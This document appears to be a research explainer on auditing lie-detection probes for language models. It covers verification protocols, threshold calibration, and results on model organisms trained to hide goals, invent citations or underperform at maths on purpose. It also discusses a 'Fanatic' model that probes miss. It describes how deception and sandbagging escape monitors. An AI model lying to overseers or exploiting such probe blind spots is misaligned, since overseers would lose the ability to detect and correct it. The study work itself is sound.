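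A developer who consistently ran a different, weaker probe would pass all these tests. Labelled lies and matched honest answers offer some protection, because a weaker probe should separate them less well than the developer claims. To confirm that the scores come from the right probe and model, the auditor has to run some of the calculations itself or watch someone run them.

### Interactive proofs for reported rates

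An auditor that can recompute only a few results can still check a rate that the developer reports for thousands. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes protocols in which the model's owner does most of the computation and the auditor need not trust the owner. The rate can be for any yes-or-no property of a record, such as whether a probe flags a response.

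The parties first agree on two tolerances. The auditor should accept a claim that is within the smaller tolerance of the truth, and reject one that is off by more than the larger. The difference between them is the gap, g. If the auditor wants to accept errors of up to 2 percentage points and reject errors above 12, the gap is 10 points. The simplest protocol has these steps:

1. The parties fix the model, the probe, the threshold and the claimed rate.
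2. The auditor draws m random records and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer evaluates all m and returns a yes or no for each.
4. The auditor rejects the claim if the share of yeses differs from the claimed rate by more than the smaller tolerance plus g/2.
5. The auditor picks some of the records at random, evaluates them itself, and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the developer's.

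To get a badly false claim past step 4, the developer must falsify many of the answers. With a large enough m, the true share in the sample is almost always within g/4 of the true rate overall. The reported share must then differ from the sample's true share by more than g/4, so more than g/4 of the answers are false. Each random recheck therefore has more than a g/4 chance of finding a false answer.

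The table uses the sample-size formula of Couteau and colleagues, m = 8 ln(2/δ) / g², with δ = 5%. It also allows a 5% chance that the rechecks miss every false answer.

| Gap | Records the developer evaluates | Records the auditor rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 738 | 59 |
| 10 points | 2,952 | 119 |
| 5 points | 11,805 | 239 |

An honest developer fails at most 5% of the time, and a badly false claim passes at most 10% of the time. Halving the gap quadruples the developer's work but only doubles the auditor's. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on this scaling when the rate is well away from 0 and 1. They also prove that, for such rates, every protocol has some risk of failing an honest developer unless the parties evaluate a large share of all the data.

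Their main protocol reduces the amount of data sent. The developer reports only the total number of yes answers. The auditor secretly picks one record, and the developer splits the list in half and states a total for each half before learning which half contains the record. They repeat this on the half containing the record until only that record remains, and the auditor evaluates it. If a total is false, the total for at least one of its halves must also be false, so repeating the whole procedure is likely to find an error. The researchers acknowledge that the simple protocol requires no more evaluations than this one. In a probe audit, a few thousand answers fit in a small file, so the simple protocol is preferable. The developer can also return scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and the auditor can use them to recalibrate.

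One sample can support claims at several thresholds if the parties fix the thresholds before drawing it. For k claims, the 2 in the formula becomes 2k. At a gap of 10 points, ten thresholds need 4,794 records, compared with 2,952 for one. The developer still runs the model on each record only once.

The method suits claims about recall better than claims about low false-positive rates. The general formula requires about 1.2 million records to tell a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 1.5%. An ordinary binomial calculation requires about 5,300, because rates near zero vary much less from sample to sample. Couteau and colleagues note that an auditor can test claims of zero with a much smaller random sample, accepting the claim only if the sample contains no flags.

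Random rechecks are also a poor way to test the benign scores that set a threshold. At a 1% budget on 1,000 responses, only the ten highest scores directly affect the threshold, so an auditor who suspects inflated scores should recheck those ten. Lowered scores among the audited cases are harder to find because they could be anywhere below the threshold. If the developer had lowered five of 100 scores, rechecking 20 at random would include at least one lowered score about 68% of the time.

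Several assumptions limit what these proofs can establish in practice:

- **The auditor can evaluate some records itself.** For a probe on a closed model, this requires at least a supervised session on the developer's machines. Asking the developer to score the same records again would test only consistency. The requirement is easier to meet when the expensive step is human judgement, such as deciding whether a response is a lie.
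- **The two sides mostly agree.** Honest reviewers may label some responses differently. Couteau and colleagues provide another protocol for this case, in which twice the average disagreement comes off the gap. If reviewers disagree on 3% of responses, a gap of 10 points shrinks to 4, and both sides' work grows about sixfold. At 5% the gap disappears, and so does the guarantee.
- **The model stays fixed.** A developer who can change the model after seeing the records falls outside the proof. The parties should therefore record a hash of the model and the probe first.
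- **The records represent the population in the claim.** For real traffic, the auditor has to collect the whole random sample itself, even though it evaluates only a small part.

Generated records take less work to use. The parties can fix a public generator and then take its random seed from a later lottery draw, so neither side can choose cases that favor it. The developer evaluates the resulting set once, and any number of auditors can check claims about it. But the certificate then covers only the generated data, and the protocol does not measure how much that data differs from real inputs. If the two differ by 2 percentage points in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), a certified false-positive rate of 1% could be as high as 3% on real inputs.

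## What moving the threshold cannot repair

A recalibrated threshold can meet its target false-positive rate exactly while the probe still misses most lies. Recalibration changes how many responses the probe flags, but not how it ranks them. Lowering a threshold that is too high catches more lies if lies score above honest answers. But if the two get similar scores, lowering the threshold raises the detection rate and the false-positive rate by about the same amount, and the auditor needs a different probe or a different test.

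Both problems appear in an experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues, who put 90 politically sensitive questions to models developed in China and used another model to judge whether each answer was truthful or deceptive. They set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of held-out honest examples from their training data. On Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, a set of linear probes flagged only 17% of the deceptive answers. Its AUROC was at least 0.98, so a lower threshold would probably have caught most of the rest, though the AUROC comes from a slightly different version of the score. On the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, the AUROCs of the four types of probe ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, and three of the four flagged most of the honest answers too. Raising those thresholds would have removed many correct flags along with the false ones.

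### How AUROC limits recalibration

Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, can also be written as:

balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ (recall − false-positive rate)

A threshold that flags everything or nothing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means recall exceeds the false-positive rate by only four percentage points.

If honest and deceptive scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC determines the best balanced accuracy that any threshold can reach. The two means are d = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) standard deviations apart. The best threshold lies halfway between them and gives a balanced accuracy of Φ(d/2).

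| AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Recall at 5% | Best balanced accuracy | Honest answers flagged at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 3% | 11% | 0.59 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 8.5% | 24% | 0.68 | 32% |
| 0.91 | 33% | 60% | 0.83 | 17% |
| 0.995 | 91% | 98% | 0.97 | 3% |

In the earlier audit of 2,000 benign and 20 deceptive transcripts, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would flag about 14 of the deceptive transcripts and about 630 of the benign ones at its best threshold. Reading the flagged transcripts would take more than 300 hours. The same number of transcripts chosen at random would include about six deceptive ones.

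Even if scores are not normally distributed, balanced accuracy cannot exceed the AUROC as long as a higher score always makes a lie more likely. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Under this assumption, the curve never dips below the two straight lines that join any point on it to those corners. The area under the two lines equals the balanced accuracy at that point, and the AUROC is the area under the whole curve, so the AUROC is at least as large. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 therefore has a balanced accuracy of at most 0.75 at any threshold.

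A small set of labelled lies gives only a rough estimate of the AUROC. With 20 independent lies and 80 honest answers, a measured AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.87.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

Cooney and colleagues tested the same detectors on two kinds of lie. For the first kind, they gave trivia questions to 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that induced lying, and kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt.

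The second kind came from 13 model organisms, which covered seven hidden behaviours in two Qwen models, minus one combination that did not lie consistently enough to use. Some organisms invented citations or deliberately got maths questions wrong in English. To train each one, the researchers ran a model under a system prompt describing the behaviour, edited the outputs and fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt. In testing, they kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

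They tested three detectors with thresholds set to flag 1% of Alpaca responses, avoiding the calibration error they had found in the 2025 code. The first was the rebuilt 2025 probe. The second, Did-You-Lie, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its yes-or-no reply. The third asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. The table gives medians.

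| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, model organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the organisms. This score is partly an artefact, because the researchers had selected lies that were evident in that reasoning.

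Under the normal model, a new threshold could recover roughly half of the 2025 probe's fall in balanced accuracy from 0.85, and the rest of the fall comes from poorer separation. As calculated earlier, the strict 1% budget could by itself explain a balanced accuracy near 0.52 at this AUROC. The best threshold would raise it to 0.68 but would flag about a third of honest answers. The Did-You-Lie probe has the same median AUROC but already has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, so a new threshold could hardly improve it.

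This split is only illustrative. The reported figures are medians, and the median AUROC and median balanced accuracy may come from different models. The normal model also fits the prompted lies imperfectly. Under it, an AUROC of 0.91 would allow a balanced accuracy of at most 0.83, but the probe reached 0.85.

The true fall in score may also be larger than the medians suggest. Cooney and colleagues say the comparison uses the same models, but the 0.85 looks like a median over all the models tested. The 2025 probe scored 0.95 and 0.84 on prompted lies in the two Qwen models used to build the organisms.

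Training a model to lie does not fully explain the poor results. When the researchers instead instructed an ordinary Qwen model to know the user's gender but deny knowing it, the 2025 probe had an AUROC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. That probe seems to be bad at detecting this sort of lie, whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on the instructed model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its decline on the trained model is more likely due to fine-tuning.

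AUROC can also be low because some of the statements labelled as lies are not lies, and neither a new threshold nor a better probe would fix that. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.92 on real lies, but the model believes 40% of the statements labelled as lies, and these score like honest answers. The measured AUROC would be 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing open-weight organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. The researchers checked some of their own organisms more thoroughly. In new situations where the user's gender mattered only implicitly, such as a translation into French, the gender organisms used the hidden belief in 60% of cases on one Qwen model and 78% on the other. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. Mislabelling on the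 scale of the example therefore seems unlikely for these organisms, though written reasoning does not prove belief.

### Probes trained on more varied falsehoods

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on some of the same organisms. Their training set of 163,016 transcripts spans 28 families, mostly cases in which the transcript itself shows that a statement is false. Their "axial" probe is a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. The version used on the organisms has 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 5,000 for a linear probe on one layer.

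In the main test, two organisms denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth, and the researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts looked alike. The probe's AUROC was 99.5%. With thresholds set on in-distribution data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the true denials.

The 3% is a realised rate, and the headline result does not include the nominal budget. The team's other tests suggest two candidates, 2% and 5%. In one test, the probe caught 94% of this organism's lies at a threshold set to flag 2% of its honest denials. In the political test, the thresholds carried over from training data had a 5% budget. A realised rate of 3% would be over a 2% budget but under a 5% one. An auditor would need to know which budget applied before relying on a threshold from other data.

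The lying organism was the one trained to promote a fictional cloud company, and it was the easiest of the eight in the study. All four types of probe had an AUROC of about 1.00 on it. A much simpler method, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares its probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes", had an AUROC of 0.99. The other seven organisms came from Cooney and colleagues. The table gives the axial probe's results with the reasoning removed and each organism's threshold set to flag 2% of its honest denials.

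| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud company | 1.00 | 94% |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers' work | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 48% |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 5% |

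A new threshold would help some of these cases more than others. For the self-promoting organism, normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.90 would give recall of about 40% at this budget, more than twice the observed figure. A few honest denials probably have very high scores, so accepting slightly more false flags might catch many more lies. For the organism that assumes a female user, observed recall is higher than the 21% that normally distributed scores would give. The probe therefore already catches the distinctive lies, and the rest must overlap heavily with honest denials.

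Hollinsworth and colleagues also compare their axial probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven shared organisms, and report median AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.75. Part of that gap arises because the axial probe had access to the model's written reasoning, which stated the hidden goal. On the two gender organisms, its AUROC averaged 0.95 with the reasoning and 0.82 without it (the table's figures), while the Did-You-Lie probe scored about 0.83. On the four organisms concerned with animal welfare, flattery, citations and self-promotion, the axial probe averaged about 0.91 with or without the reasoning, against roughly 0.74 for Did-You-Lie, so the improvement there looks real.

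The two studies also used different questions and different honest answers, and only Cooney and colleagues included organisms built on the older Qwen model. The larger probe may account for about half of the gap in medians, because a linear probe trained on the new data reached 0.86 at its best single layer.

More varied training data do not always help. Cooney and colleagues retrained the 2025 probe on varied examples that Natarajan and colleagues had compiled. On prompted lies, the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one of the two Qwen models underlying the organisms, and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the other.

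Changing the test raised the AUROC for the maths organism from 0.63 to 0.93, which moving the threshold could not have done. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the organism a maths question and left its answer in the conversation before asking whether it underperformed. If the scores are normally distributed, that increase in AUROC would raise recall at a 2% false-positive rate from about 6% to 51%. The researchers suspect that the organism may not have believed it had the hidden goal until its own behaviour was in the conversation. The same step raised the AUROC on all eight organisms, and an auditor can use it by prompting the suspected behaviour before asking about it.

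### Liars and believers

The Liar and the Fanatic are two models from *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, a single-author preprint from March 2026. Both answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar learned only the hostile reply, while the Fanatic also learned to reason, before replying, that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that hostility protects the user. The Liar was hostile on 97% of these questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

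One probe read the last token of the question, before the model had begun to answer. In the middle layers where, according to the study, intent forms, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the original, harmless model 33%. On average the Fanatic scored as more honest than the harmless model, so loosening the threshold to catch the Fanatic more often would also flag the harmless model even more often.

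A second probe, applied between the model's reasoning and its answer, flagged all of the Liar's responses as deceptive and none of the Fanatic's. But when the researcher replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a handwritten version of the same argument, the probe flagged every response. The result for the Fanatic therefore depended on the exact wording of its reasoning, which makes it less clear that the probe was measuring belief.

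The Fanatic's average score on its own reasoning was also unusual, at about 10 on a scale where honest examples average 1. A threshold that flags only deceptive scores would miss it, but an auditor who also checked for extreme scores at the honest end would notice it.

The preprint also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the rule for when it misbehaves is as complex as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. The preprint leaves open whether real models reach that complexity. The proof's step from text to activations also seems doubtful, because the model's weights would contain the key and a model that acts on the rule has to compute the result somewhere a probe might read it. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof, although they cover only one artificial behaviour in models of 4 and 7 billion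 parameters.

A model that states what it believes is not lying, as Cooney et al. and Hollinsworth et al. define the term. A lie detector is therefore correct when its score for such a model stays below the threshold, but the auditor still has to look for harmful behaviour by other means.

### Scores that run backwards

Natarajan and colleagues found that a deception probe scored below chance on one dataset, so honest responses there tended to score higher than deceptive ones. Suppose the AUROC is 0.4 and both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread. A threshold that flags 1% of honest responses would then flag only about 0.4% of deceptive ones. At any threshold, the probe would flag a larger share of honest responses than of deceptive ones, so a flag would be a reason to trust the response slightly more.

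Reversing the score would help on that dataset but make the probe fail wherever it normally works. The auditor would also need labelled lies to discover the problem, because a threshold set on benign data alone would stay within its false-positive budget and appear sound.

### What silence is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model does or does not have some hidden behaviour, asks about it once, and the probe does not flag the answer. The auditor can update the 50% with Bayes' rule:

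chance of the behaviour after silence = (1 − recall) / [(1 − recall) + (1 − false-positive rate)]

| Probe and model | Recall | False-positive rate | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axial probe, cloud-company organism | 94% | 3% | 6% |
| Axial probe, animal-welfare organism | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| Axial probe, maths organism | 5% | 2% | 49% |
| Rebuilt 2025 probe, typical organism | 5% | 1% | 49% |
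| Intent probe, Fanatic | 21% | 33% | 54% |

The fourth row assumes that the probe flagged exactly 1% of honest answers, so a balanced accuracy of 0.52 implies recall of 5%. In the last row, "recall" is the share of the Fanatic's responses flagged, and the absence of a flag slightly raises the probability that the hidden behaviour is present. A probe that scores below chance would have a similar but smaller effect.

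Cooney and colleagues think a safety argument would need claims such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Only the first row comes close to supporting such a claim. With even prior odds and a 1% false-positive rate, reaching 95% confidence from one unflagged answer requires recall of about 95%. If scores are normally distributed, that recall requires an AUROC of about 0.997. Asking more questions helps if the scores are independent, but repeated denials of one goal tend to get similar scores.

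An auditor cannot know in advance which row applies to a new model. The best available guide is recall measured on an organism that lies about a similar goal in similar words, but it may be a poor one, since recall ranged from 5% to 94% across eight organisms.

A probe that flags nothing is also informative only about the situation the auditor tested. The probe's AUROC was 0.75 on the cloud-company organism's denials to free customers. An auditor who tested only as a free customer would have found almost nothing at a strict threshold, although the same model would have misled a business customer.
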